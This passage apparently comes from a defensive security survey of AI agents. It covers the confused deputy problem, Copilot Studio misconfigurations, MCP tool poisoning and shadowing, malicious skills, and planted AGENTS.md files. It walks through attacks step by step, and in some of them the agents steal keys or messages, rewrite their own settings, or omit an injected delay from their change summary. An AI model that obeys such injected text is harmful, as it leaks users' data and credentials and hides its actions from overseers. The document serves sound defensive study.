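Much tool misuse follows the pattern of the confused deputy problem, which can arise with a single agent as well as in a group. Suppose an intern is not allowed to open the company's salary file, but the personnel department's agent is. The intern asks the agent what five managers earn, and the agent requests the file. The file server confirms that the agent's account has access, but nothing checks whether the intern has access, so the intern gets the salaries.

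Ordinary programs can make the same mistake, but most accept only a few kinds of request, so a developer can decide in advance who may make each kind. An agent accepts anything a person can put into words, so its developer can't decide this in advance for every possible request.

One remedy is for the agent to use the requester's credentials. The file server then checks the intern's access and refuses. This stops users from using the agent's authority, but it doesn't stop an outsider who plants instructions in what the agent reads. In EchoLeak, the outsider used the employee's access, so checking the employee's permissions would not have helped.

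The other remedy is to give the agent less authority, so that whoever steers it can do less. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Any access beyond that is excessive privilege, which may go unnoticed for years because it doesn't affect how well the agent does its job.

### Unit 42's experiments

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested how much an attacker can do when an agent's developer makes ordinary mistakes. The researchers built an investment assistant out of three agents. One talked to the customer and assigned work to the other two, another found and read financial news, and the third managed the customer's portfolio using a database, a source of stock prices and a tool for running code. They built one version on each of two open-source frameworks, CrewAI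 and AutoGen, with the same instructions, models and tools, and ran the same nine attacks on both.

Palo Alto Networks attributes most of the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools rather than to the framework. Three of the attacks made the assistant reveal its setup, including the agents' roles, their instructions, and the inputs and outputs of their tools. The other six obtained data the attacker should not have been able to reach.

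| What the attacker obtained | Tool | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a private server on the internal network | Web reader | The tool could open any address |
| Credential files from the host machine | Code tool | A folder shared with the host contained the files |
| An access token for a cloud account | Code tool | The tool could reach the cloud provider's internal service that issues tokens |
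| Records from a table of all customers' transactions | Database tool | The tool passed unchecked input to the database |
| Another customer's transaction | Database tool | The tool didn't check whose record it was |
| A customer's conversation history | Web reader | The assistant read a hostile page, and the tool could open any address |

In the last attack, the attacker only needed to place text on a web page that the assistant would read. In the others, the attacker was an ordinary user of the assistant.

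Palo Alto Networks concludes that an attacker does not always need prompt injection. The clearest example is the theft of a single transaction. The assistant has a tool that looks up transactions by number, and the attacker asks for one that belongs to someone else. Apart from the number, the request is the same as one an honest customer might make, so a filter has nothing suspicious to detect. Better instructions to the agent would do little, because looking up transactions is part of its job. The company still lists prompt injection as a relevant threat here, which stretches the term, but the only remedy it names for this attack is scanning the tool for vulnerabilities.

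The attack on the internal network was almost as simple. The attacker asked the assistant to read a "news" site that was really a private server, and the first agent passed the request to the news agent as usual. Narrower instructions might help here, and the researchers wrote a stricter set that limits each agent's responsibilities and the inputs it may give its tools. They don't consider these instructions sufficient, because a more advanced injection could still get past them. A rule in the web reader that blocks internal addresses would work even if the agent accepted the attacker's request.

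The researchers built the assistant themselves, so the experiments show what these mistakes can lead to, but not how often companies make them. A configuration review could find the shared folder and the unrestricted network access, but not the two database flaws, which were in the tool's code.

### Which settings limit the damage

The tools available to an agent limit how much damage an attack can do. A tool's name often doesn't show how much the tool can do. A "database" tool may be able to read one table or change all of them, and a mail tool may be able to write only to colleagues or to anyone. For agents that run commands, lists of permitted commands generally protect better than lists of forbidden ones. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that 69.0% to 98.6% of the forbidden lists they studied did not fully block what they were meant to block.

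An agent may act with the credentials of the person making the request, the person who built it, or an account created only for the agent. Sharing settings limit who can make requests, and approval settings give a person a last chance to stop a harmful call. Broad preapprovals remove that chance, and they appear in public code repositories.

A reviewer has to consider these settings together. An agent that runs on its builder's credentials gives nobody new access while the builder is its only user. Sharing the agent gives other people new access, even though its tools, their scope and its credentials stay the same. A combination of tools can also be dangerous even if each tool is harmless by itself.

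### Microsoft's ten checks

The most detailed public list of such settings covers Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents with little or no code. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls its maker, may work in sales or support and have no security training. Microsoft (2026) describes ten misconfigurations that its security researchers have seen in real organizations, but gives no figures for how common each is.

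Microsoft also publishes queries that check for these settings statically. Microsoft Defender, its security software, records each agent's settings in a table, and each query finds the agents whose settings match a pattern.

Some terms in the list are specific to the product. A topic is a scripted part of a conversation, and an action is a step the agent can take, such as sending a message. A connector is a ready-made link to another service that comes with sign-in, logging and usage limits. With generative orchestration, the model chooses tools and their inputs as it works instead of following a script.

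| Misconfiguration | What an attacker could do | What the queries look for | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing with the whole organization or broad groups | Use any employee's account as a way in | Agents open to the whole organization or to other organizations | Share with small groups based on role |
| 2. No authentication | Use the agent with only a link | User authentication set to "None" | Require sign-in, and enforce it by policy |
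| 3. Risky direct web requests | Intercept data, or reach a service without the usual controls | Unencrypted requests, unusual ports, and requests to services that have a connector | Use connectors and encryption; restrict direct requests to development |
| 4. Email that can carry data out | Make the agent send internal data to an outsider | Mail tools whose inputs the model fills in; mail to external addresses | Fix the recipient or allow only approved domains |
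| 5. Dormant agents, actions and connections | Call a forgotten agent that still has access | Published agents unused for 30 days, drafts unchanged for 30 days, unused actions, and dormant connections with the maker's credentials | Remove or quarantine them |
| 6. Maker's credentials | Do through the agent what its maker may do | Published agents with actions that run on the maker's connection; MCP tools that do the same | Use the user's credentials or a limited account for the agent |
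| 7. Credentials written into the agent | Copy a key and use it elsewhere | Text in the format of common keys and tokens | Keep secrets in a vault and fetch them at runtime |
| 8. MCP tools | Use a forgotten or overly powerful connection | Any agent with an MCP tool | Remove tools nobody needs; allow only approved servers |
| 9. No instructions | Steer the agent more easily | Published agents with generative orchestration and no instructions | State the agent's purpose and limits |
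| 10. No active owner | Exploit outdated settings that nobody maintains | Agents whose owners no longer have an enabled account | Assign a new owner or retire the agent |

Some query matches are stronger evidence of a problem than others. When a query finds a key written into an agent, someone usually has to replace the key. An MCP tool may be there for a good reason, and Microsoft's documentation advises asking the owner whether the agent still needs it, so the query for these tools is effectively an inventory. An unused action may pose no immediate risk, according to the query series *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, but it can still hold connection details or credentials.

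Some queries also cover only part of the relevant risk. Microsoft warns against sharing agents with broad security groups, but the sharing query in *Copilot Studio AI Agents* matches only agents that are open to a whole organization or beyond, so it would miss an agent shared with one group of 10,000 people. Microsoft also warns about agents that ask users to sign in only on demand, but the published query for missing authentication looks for the value "None", and the table records the timing of sign-in in a separate field. To cover these risks fully, a reviewer has to check both authentication fields and the size of each group.

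An agent that runs on its maker's credentials is the clearest case of a confused deputy in the list. Every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions, and the agent keeps those permissions after the maker has finished testing and published it. Microsoft says makers often end up with this setting because it is the default for certain tools, but also says Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default and warns makers who change this. Both can be true if the defaults vary between tools, so a reviewer should check each tool separately.

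The query's description in *Copilot Studio AI Agents* recommends replacing the maker's credentials with a managed identity or service principal, which are accounts for software instead of people. That removes the maker's personal access from the agent. However, all users still share the new account's access, so the problem returns if an administrator gives it broad permissions.

The checks on email and on missing instructions show the difference between enforcing a limit and asking the model to follow one. If the maker fixes the recipient of a mail action, an injected instruction can't redirect the message. Where the recipient has to vary, Microsoft's guidance on generative orchestration describes a rule that limits recipients to one domain. Neither rule controls what the message contains. Instructions only influence the model, but Microsoft calls them the primary way to align a generative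 model with its purpose, and an agent without any is easier for an attacker to steer.

The queries can return nothing even when an organization has risky agents. Microsoft's documentation warns that they don't work, or return nothing, if the organization hasn't deployed the services that fill the table. Since July 1, 2026, these checks have also required a license for Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, reports that this raises costs for customers who previously had similar features through other Defender products.

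Microsoft also replaced the table in the same move, so teams that saved copies of the queries have to update them. Before the change, Microsoft warned that existing Agent 365 rules for blocking harmful actions would stop blocking on July 1 until customers redefined them. A reviewer who last checked those rules in the spring should check them again.

### The help desk agent

Microsoft illustrates the list with a help desk agent. A support team member gives the agent simple instructions and uses an MCP tool to connect it to a company database, so it can pull customer information from internal tables. (Another version of Microsoft's account identifies the database as Dataverse, Microsoft's data store for business applications.) The team member then decides that the agent doesn't need authentication, reasoning that it is only shared internally and that the data belongs to employees anyway. The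 security team gets no alert, and nobody reviews the agent before it goes live.

Microsoft states that this agent has more than half of the ten risks (at least six) but doesn't list them. The description alone supports fewer than six.

Two risks are certain because the description states that the agent has no authentication (number 2) and has an MCP tool (number 8). A third, the use of the maker's credentials (number 6), very probably follows from the missing authentication. According to the entry on unauthenticated agents in *Copilot Studio AI Agents*, such an agent signs in as its maker when it uses a resource that requires sign-in, as a company database almost certainly does. A reviewer could confirm this risk by checking the credentials on the database connection.

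Broad sharing (number 1) is likely but less certain, because "shared internally" could mean the whole company or only the support team. The intended audience matters less than usual here because the agent has no authentication, so anyone with the link can use it.

The remaining risks need facts that the description doesn't give:

- **Web requests and email (3 and 4):** The reviewer would need the full list of tools. The description mentions only the database connection.
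- **Dormant parts (5):** The agent is new, so it can't yet have been idle for 30 days. The maker may still have left unused actions in it.
- **Written-in credentials (7):** The reviewer would have to search the topics and actions for keys.
- **Missing instructions (9):** The agent has simple instructions, so the query for empty ones would not match. Microsoft's wider description also covers incomplete instructions, and a reviewer would have to read them to judge.
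- **No active owner (10):** The maker presumably still works at the company. This risk would arise if the maker left and nobody took over.

The agent's description is enough to confirm two risks, and two others are likely. Microsoft counted at least six, perhaps because it had other details of the agent in mind.

The four alone are enough for a serious leak. A stranger who obtains the link can ask the agent for customer information, and the agent can fetch it using the maker's access. The stranger doesn't need to inject any instructions, because the maker built the agent to answer questions from the database. The database's access records might attribute the reads to the maker, which would make the leak harder to investigate.

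Requiring sign-in would keep strangers out, but every employee with access to the agent could still read whatever the maker can read. To prevent that, the maker would also have to switch the database connection to the user's own credentials, which the agent can use only if the user has signed in.

### When broad access is intended

One objection to such checks is that some agents are meant to have broad access. A city that builds an agent to answer questions about garbage collection wants residents to use it without an account. A company may want every employee to be able to use an agent that explains the travel policy. Microsoft's queries would flag both, and a security team that closed every flagged agent would shut down useful services.

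Microsoft recommends confirming each agent's purpose and owner before changing anything. The reviewer asks the owner for the business reason behind broad sharing, public access, external communication or elevated permissions. If the agent has no authentication, the reviewer checks that its owner designed it for the public and that company policy allows this. The reviewer also checks the agent's topics, actions and knowledge sources for internal information. The city's agent would pass if it could read only the collection schedule, but not if it could also look up residents' accounts.

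This procedure requires an owner to ask, so ownerless agents deserve more attention than their tenth place on the list suggests. An agent can keep running with all its connections after its owner leaves the company or loses their account. The query in *AI Agents* finds such agents by comparing their owners with the list of enabled accounts. A security team can then look for a new owner. If nobody can explain what the agent is for, the team can quarantine it, then retire it if no one misses it.

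However, a reviewer can't rely on the owner's explanation alone and has to compare it with what the settings allow. The help desk agent's owner turned off authentication deliberately and could have given a reason, but it was a bad one, because the tables held customer information and the setting let in people from outside the company. Microsoft also advises organizations to decide in advance when they permit public access or broad sharing and who must approve it, so that the maker doesn't decide alone.

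## Malicious and vulnerable tool servers and skills

Few owners write every part of an agent themselves. To let an agent handle mail or control a browser, they usually find an MCP server in a public registry, copy a few lines into a file such as mcp.json and restart the agent. They get skills in much the same way, from marketplaces where strangers upload folders of instructions and scripts.

The copied lines point to a local program or a remote address, and the server running there supplies its own tool descriptions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how the scaffolding merges the descriptions from all connected servers into one list and sends it to the model with each request.

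A third-party tool server supplies both code, which runs when the model calls a tool, and tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls anything. A description can influence the model even if the user never needs that tool. Programs that scan code for flaws usually ignore descriptions because they treat them as documentation. The descriptions aren't in mcp.json either, which holds only the server's program or address. To see them, a reviewer has to read the server's source code or connect to the server and request its tool list.

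Skills are harder to judge than tool descriptions because they are supposed to contain instructions to the model, which would look out of place in a tool description. A reviewer has to decide whether each instruction fits the skill's stated purpose. For example, an instruction to upload a file is normal in a skill for publishing websites but suspicious in one for formatting spreadsheets.

### Tool poisoning and tool shadowing

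In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description so that the model does something beyond the tool's stated purpose. Li and Gao illustrate it with a tool that adds two numbers. Its description tells the model that the tool needs the contents of a private key file as an extra input. When the user asks for a sum, the attack runs as follows:

1. The model reads the description and calls the scaffolding's own file-reading tool.
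2. The scaffolding returns the contents of the key file.
3. The model calls the adding tool with the two numbers and the key.
4. The attacker's server keeps the key and returns the correct sum.

The code of the adding tool can be completely ordinary, because the scaffolding's own tool reads the file.

In tool shadowing, text from one server changes how the model uses a tool from another. Suppose an agent is connected to a legitimate mail server and a malicious calculator server. The calculator's description falsely states where the mail tool should send messages. When the user asks the agent to send a customer a quote, the agent sends it to the attacker. The model never calls the calculator, so the log shows only the legitimate mail tool sending an email.

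In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs gave an early demonstration of an attack by a malicious tool server, which NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recounts. The agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. Descriptions from the malicious server led the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or asking for approval. The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it later, so a check at installation would not have caught the attack.

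Li and Gao tested such attacks on four applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) with up to three models each, running every combination five times. Poisoned descriptions that targeted the applications' built-in tools worked every time with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o, they worked in one to four runs out of five, depending on the application. In its reasoning, Gemini sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal but still followed them.

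Five runs are enough to show that an attack can work, but too few to estimate how often it does. All three models also predate recent gains in resistance to prompt injection. Still, a poisoned tool description gives the attacker more chances than a hostile email, because the model rereads the description with every request for as long as the server stays connected.

The applications did little to stop the attacks. By default they asked the user to confirm each tool call, but all four also let users preapprove calls. Three showed only a short summary of each call by default, so a user would learn that an email had gone out but not that it had gone to the wrong address. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a shadowed call, and sometimes displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

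A tool can also mislead the model through its results. Li and Gao wrote false error messages claiming that a required input was missing, and these generally worked more often than poisoned descriptions. Reading every description before installing a server would not catch this attack, because the message appears only when the tool runs.

### Malicious parts and honest parts with flaws

A malicious server or skill is designed to work against its user. A vulnerable one contains an honest developer's mistake and does harm only if someone else exploits that mistake. An owner should remove a malicious server or skill and replace any credentials it could reach, while a vulnerable one usually needs an update.

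MCP-Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, was vulnerable but not malicious. It accepted unverified input that could let an attacker run code, and its developers fixed this in version 0.14.1. NSA cites it as an example of familiar weaknesses recurring in new AI tools.

A tool description can also create risk without malicious intent. Li and Gao found an email server whose description contains an instruction for the model to call a second tool that removes handled messages from the inbox. The developer probably meant this as a convenience. But if another connected server offers a tool with the same name, the application may run the wrong one. In Li and Gao's tests, Cursor always ran the tool from whichever server came first in the configuration file, even when the model had chosen the other. Cursor's developers classified this as a functional issue. A scanner that flagged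 the email server's description would have found a weakness that an attacker could exploit, rather than an attack.

An attacker can also take over a legitimate server or its registry listing. Four of the registries that Li and Gao examined only list servers and link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. In 212 listings, the linked GitHub account no longer existed, and in another 304 the owner had renamed the account and left the old name free. Anyone who registered one of these names could put a different server behind a listing that users already trust. Li and Gao also found nine GitHub access tokens in 5,659 configuration examples on one registry, mcp.so, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. An attacker could use such a token to rewrite the owner's server directly.

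On npm, a large public registry for JavaScript code, Li and Gao found 408 groups of server packages whose names differed only in an added part such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers are probably honest, but a user can't tell from the name which package is official. All these numbers count opportunities for an attacker, and Li and Gao don't report that anyone had used them.

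### Studies of server code

The first large study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025), examined 1,899 open-source servers and reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes its method as static analysis combined with a hybrid pipeline. The 5.5% may include servers whose developers meant no harm, since honest text can resemble poisoning, as the email server shows.

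Li and Gao collected far more servers, 67,057 from six registries, in June and July 2025. Their code scan covered only the four registries that link to code elsewhere, so the full total can't be used to calculate how common flaws are. The scan flagged 833 servers as having exploitable flaws. The share of analyzed servers that were flagged ranged from 1.2% on MCP Store to 4.4% on mcp.so. The researchers checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, a precision of about 90%. They suggest that MCP Store may vet its servers better, but that seems doubtful because it also had the largest share of listings with no files (4.25%) and of servers without a README, the usual setup guide (10.1%).

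The scan found suspicious descriptions in only 18 servers, most of them deliberate demonstrations, including one built to teach people about insecure servers. Five others had the same problem as the email server. This is a lower rate than the 5.5% that Hasan and colleagues reported, but Li and Gao searched for particular phrases and attention-grabbing labels, so their method would miss a poisoned description in plain, polite language.

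*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used a language model and conventional code analysis to examine 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, the most of any study covered here, and almost a third of them involve a combination of tools. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of the reported flaws, drawn from 100 servers, in isolated copies and succeeded with 124 (83%).

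If the same precision held for the whole collection, about 22,000 of the reports would describe real flaws. The total doesn't show how many servers have a problem, because one server can produce many reports, and Zha and colleagues don't present it as a measure of how common vulnerabilities are. The researchers also assume that the server's developer is honest, so none of these reports is evidence of malice.

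### Tests of live servers

Source code doesn't show how a running server is set up. The operator may have put a sign-in page in front of it, or left out one that the code supports. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) therefore contacted servers open to the internet. He searched eleven sources for addresses in July 2026, confirmed 640 working servers, and tested 414 of them. The tests sent requests that would reveal a flaw without changing or keeping any data.

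Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the developers. When he published, 19 were public and 49 were still confidential to give the developers time to fix them. One document-search server passed the user's text to its database unchecked. Another opened any web address it received, including that of the internal service that issues credentials for its cloud account, until its developer limited it to approved sites. Both flaws resemble mistakes that Unit 42 built into its experimental investment assistant, so those experiments were realistic in at least this respect.

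The most quoted result is that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth, a standard sign-in system that issues limited tokens instead of sharing passwords. Some of those 380 still required a fixed token or key, although some of the tokens were empty or easy to predict. A better measure of unprotected servers comes from one of Padilla's July scans, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

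Both percentages probably overstate the problem for servers in general, because the sample excluded servers that rejected the first request, and well-protected servers are the most likely to do that. However, Padilla notes that Zhou and colleagues also found OAuth missing from most of the 7,973 live servers whose sign-in they checked earlier in 2026.

The worst exposures were tools that run commands. Padilla identified these tools by their names and descriptions and counted 687 that required no credentials. The number of servers may be smaller, since one server can offer several tools. Anyone who found such a tool could try to run code on the machine behind it without having to deceive a model.

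Of the 464 servers that responded on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this to experiments and temporary deployments. A server address in an owner's configuration file may therefore soon stop working, and an inventory of remote servers goes out of date within days.

One researcher did all the manual checking, and the accuracy of his automated tests has not been measured. The study also leaves out local servers, which outsiders can't contact and which may be the majority.

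### Studies of skills

Three studies from early 2026 examined skills on public marketplaces. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu and colleagues, analyzed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces using static checks and a language model, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The most common vulnerabilities were patterns that could send data out (13.3% of skills) or give the skill more access than it should have (11.8%). The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions.

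These patterns often come from carelessness rather than malice. For example, a skill that sends a document to an outside service for conversion moves data off the user's machine, and whether that is a problem depends on the document and on what the user expected. Liu and colleagues classified 5.2% of the skills, about 1,600, as having severe patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent.

Their later study, *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, used a stricter test, counting a skill as malicious only after verifying its behavior. Of 98,380 skills from two community registries, it confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. Some stole credentials, while others used their instructions to take over the agent's decisions. A single actor, who used a template to imitate known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

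The security company Snyk published a technical report in February 2026 on 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. Snyk's scanner found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of them. Human reviewers then examined the suspicious skills and confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9% of the total).

### Why the rates can't be compared

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Static analysis and hybrid pipeline | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
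| Li and Gao | Servers listed in four registries | Static analysis, with 41 results checked by hand | 833 with exploitable flaws (1.2% to 4.4% by registry) |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Language model and code analysis, with 150 results checked by hand | 27,123 reports |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Live tests, with findings checked by hand | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 skills | Static checks and a language model | 26.1% with a vulnerability |
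| Liu and colleagues, February | 98,380 skills | Verified behavior | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | Scanner, then human review | 76 malicious (1.9%) |

The rates for skills range from 0.16% to 26.1%, a factor of about 160, because the lower figure covers only skills confirmed to be malicious, while the higher one covers any skill with a weakness. The same researcher led both studies, about a month apart. In the first, 5.2% of skills showed apparent malicious intent, more than thirty times the rate the team later confirmed. Many of those skills were probably harmless. Some skills may also have been malicious without showing it under test, so 0.16% is best read as a minimum.

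Snyk and Liu and colleagues both counted confirmed malicious skills, but Snyk's rate is about twelve times higher. The most likely reason is their choice of marketplaces and dates. Malicious uploads come in bursts, and one attacker who uploads many skills can change the result. Without the attacker who imitated brands, the rate in Liu and colleagues' study would fall by more than half, to about 0.07%. The measured rate also drops just after a marketplace removes a batch of malicious uploads.

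The server studies also count different things. Hasan and colleagues give a share of servers, Zha and colleagues count reports, and Padilla counts individual vulnerabilities. Padilla's 68 vulnerabilities in 414 servers don't mean that 16% of the servers are vulnerable, since one server may have several. "Tool poisoning" has no fixed meaning. Padilla's automated tests flagged it on 47 of the 414 servers (11%), using checks that also look for tool lists that change unexpectedly, and he warns that these counts are estimates. Li and Gao found their 18 suspicious servers by searching for certain phrases.

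The number of MCP servers is unknown. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a Censys scan that found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April 2026. Padilla cites a Censys search from May 1 that returned about 21,000. The number is very unlikely to have grown by two thirds within days, so the two searches must have counted different things.

The confirmed rates are more useful for deciding whether to install a particular skill, and they suggest that most skills are not attacks. The higher rates for ordinary weaknesses matter more when deciding how much access to give a skill after installing it.

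### What the July 2026 revision changed

On July 28, 2026, four days after Padilla's last scan, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, released a major revision. Its main purpose was to make large services easier to run, but it also changed how servers recognize their users.

Previously, an agent could open a session with a remote server and receive a session number, which it sent with every later request so the server could link that request to earlier ones. The revision removes these sessions, so the server now handles each request independently. A server that needs to keep information between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the model a label called a state handle, which the model sends back as an ordinary input to the next tool call.

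If a server doesn't check who owns a handle, an attacker who guesses or steals one could reach another user's cart. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says servers must not treat having a handle as proof of identity. Servers that use authorization must verify every request and should tie each handle to the signed-in user. The Agentic AI Foundation also advises operators to check ownership on every call. Kale points out that a handle is now text in the conversation, so a hidden instruction might get the model to reveal it. Stolen session numbers posed a similar danger, but the model didn't normally see session numbers.

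Other changes reduce risk. In *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis from the network security company Akamai, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri welcome the end of session theft and of prompts that a server could send to a user at any moment. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the agent's side must now also check which sign-in service issued a response, if the response names one, and must not reuse one service's credentials with another.

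The revision moved some responsibility for security to developers, but less than two accounts suggest. Zavodchik and colleagues conclude that responsibility for critical security boundaries has moved to developers, and Kale likewise sees enforcement moving from the protocol to developers and users' machines. In May, before the revision, NSA observed that the protocol already left developers to decide whether to connect a session to an identity at all, and quoted the project's own statement that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles. Developers who relied on session numbers now have to build a replacement, but those who never checked identities were neglecting this responsibility before the revision.

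Authorization remains optional under the new version. Akamai's researchers describe a forced move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements, but none of the listed changes requires a server to use authorization. The stricter rules apply only to servers that choose to use it, so a server that was open to anyone in early July can stay that way.

The revision also does not require anyone to check whether a tool's description is honest. That task stays with the agent's owner, and a configuration file helps little because it shows which servers an agent uses, but not what their tool descriptions contain or whether the servers check handles. NSA advises organizations to choose servers that someone still maintains, give them the strictest review in any existing code audit process, run them locally where possible, and keep an internal registry of approved ones. With such a registry, a reviewer can at least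 check whether somebody has examined each server declared in the file.

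## Attacks that change an agent's configuration, and checks for change

When a company approves an MCP server, its reviewer sees only the current version, and the developer can change the server later. Anyone who can write to the agent's files can also change which servers it uses, what it may do without asking and which instructions it reads first.

### Why attackers change configuration

A change to a settings file takes effect each time an agent loads the file, whereas an instruction in an email affects an agent only while the email, or a note based on it, is in the model's context. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* notes that the change also reaches every agent that shares the file. For example, a changed file in a shared repository can reach the machine of every developer who works from it.

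The change can also outlast the weakness that made it possible. Suppose an agent follows a hidden instruction to add a malicious MCP server to its own settings. If the owner then switches to a model that would have resisted the instruction, the server still starts with every session, because the scaffolding reads the settings and starts it without involving the model.

### The planted file in a Downloads folder

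In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, described an attack of this kind in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. According to the report, a coding agent on a customer's computer was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there. The agent tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package, but the company's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

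The incident shows that someone wrote an instruction file to attack coding agents, and that an agent on a real machine began to follow it. The rest of the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

The researchers ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine. The file contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an MCP server to its settings, and starting that server installed the package. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator and the researchers ran the real package only once. The altered settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any project would start the attacker's server.

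For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that presented a settings change as setup for a company's internal gateway. The change actually sent the agent's requests and the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time. It normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, and the researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex. The tests on the two agents used different files with different aims, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure how much more vulnerable Codex is.

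How the file reached the customer is not known. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and content to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notice, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, the user must then start an agent in that folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder the user has trusted, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

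Forever Security estimates that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. Elsewhere in the same post, it makes the much weaker claim that half of the companies it measured had employees running such assistants at all. Both figures are shares of companies, so neither means that half of all developers are exposed. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that the post also serves as advertising. He adds that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can now reach both products.

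Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow the instruction file in their folder. Reading the file is intended behavior, but a product could still require a person's approval before an agent changes its own settings. Owners can reduce the risk themselves by starting agents only in project folders and removing Downloads from the trusted folders.

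### Instruction files rewritten by other software

An attacker can also change an instruction file through a dependency, which is someone else's code that a project includes. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an experiment by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team wrote a malicious library and included it in a small program that printed a greeting. The attack then ran as follows:

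1. A developer asked Codex to change the wording of the greeting.
2. Codex built the program, which ran the library's code.
3. The library recognized that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote its own AGENTS.md.
4. Codex followed the new file. It added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary of the changes.

The agent's lack of internet access during the task didn't prevent the attack because the malicious code was already in the project. The attack only caused a delay, but the same method could have led the agent to make other changes.

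NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker must already be able to run code. The agent still helps the attacker, who doesn't need to understand the victim's program because the agent can analyze it. The developer then sees the result as a proposed change from a tool they trust.

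Attackers have since used dependencies in a similar way. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. Other attackers put hostile settings in a project from the start. Google Cloud describes a task file for the Cursor editor in a folder named as a coding challenge. Opening the folder could lead to the download of hidden code. Security products failed to detect the file for several days after someone submitted it to VirusTotal, a scanning service. An analyst later confirmed it was malicious, and Google linked the file to a threat actor it tracks.

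MITRE has also examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and charted the order of the attackers' steps to find "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. A defender who blocks a chokepoint can stop attacks that begin in different ways. Changing an agent's configuration could be a chokepoint for attackers who want lasting control, since a hidden instruction, a malicious dependency and a stolen account can all lead to the same edited file.

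### Approval that outlasts what the user approved

When a developer first opens a project, a coding agent usually asks whether to trust the folder. In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents kept this approval after the files in the folder had changed. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* gives the following sequence:

1. A developer opens a shared project with harmless settings and trusts the folder.
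2. An attacker changes the command that starts one of the project's MCP servers. The change arrives as an ordinary commit, perhaps from a colleague's stolen account.
3. The developer downloads the latest version of the project and opens the agent.
4. The agent runs the changed command without asking again.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks something and later uses it without checking again. Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit this flaw in Claude Code.

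All three companies closed the reports without treating the behavior as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents as they change, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also regarded the project as already trusted. It added that asking users repeatedly would cause approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that several developer tools might all ask about the same change. Google said the behavior was intended.

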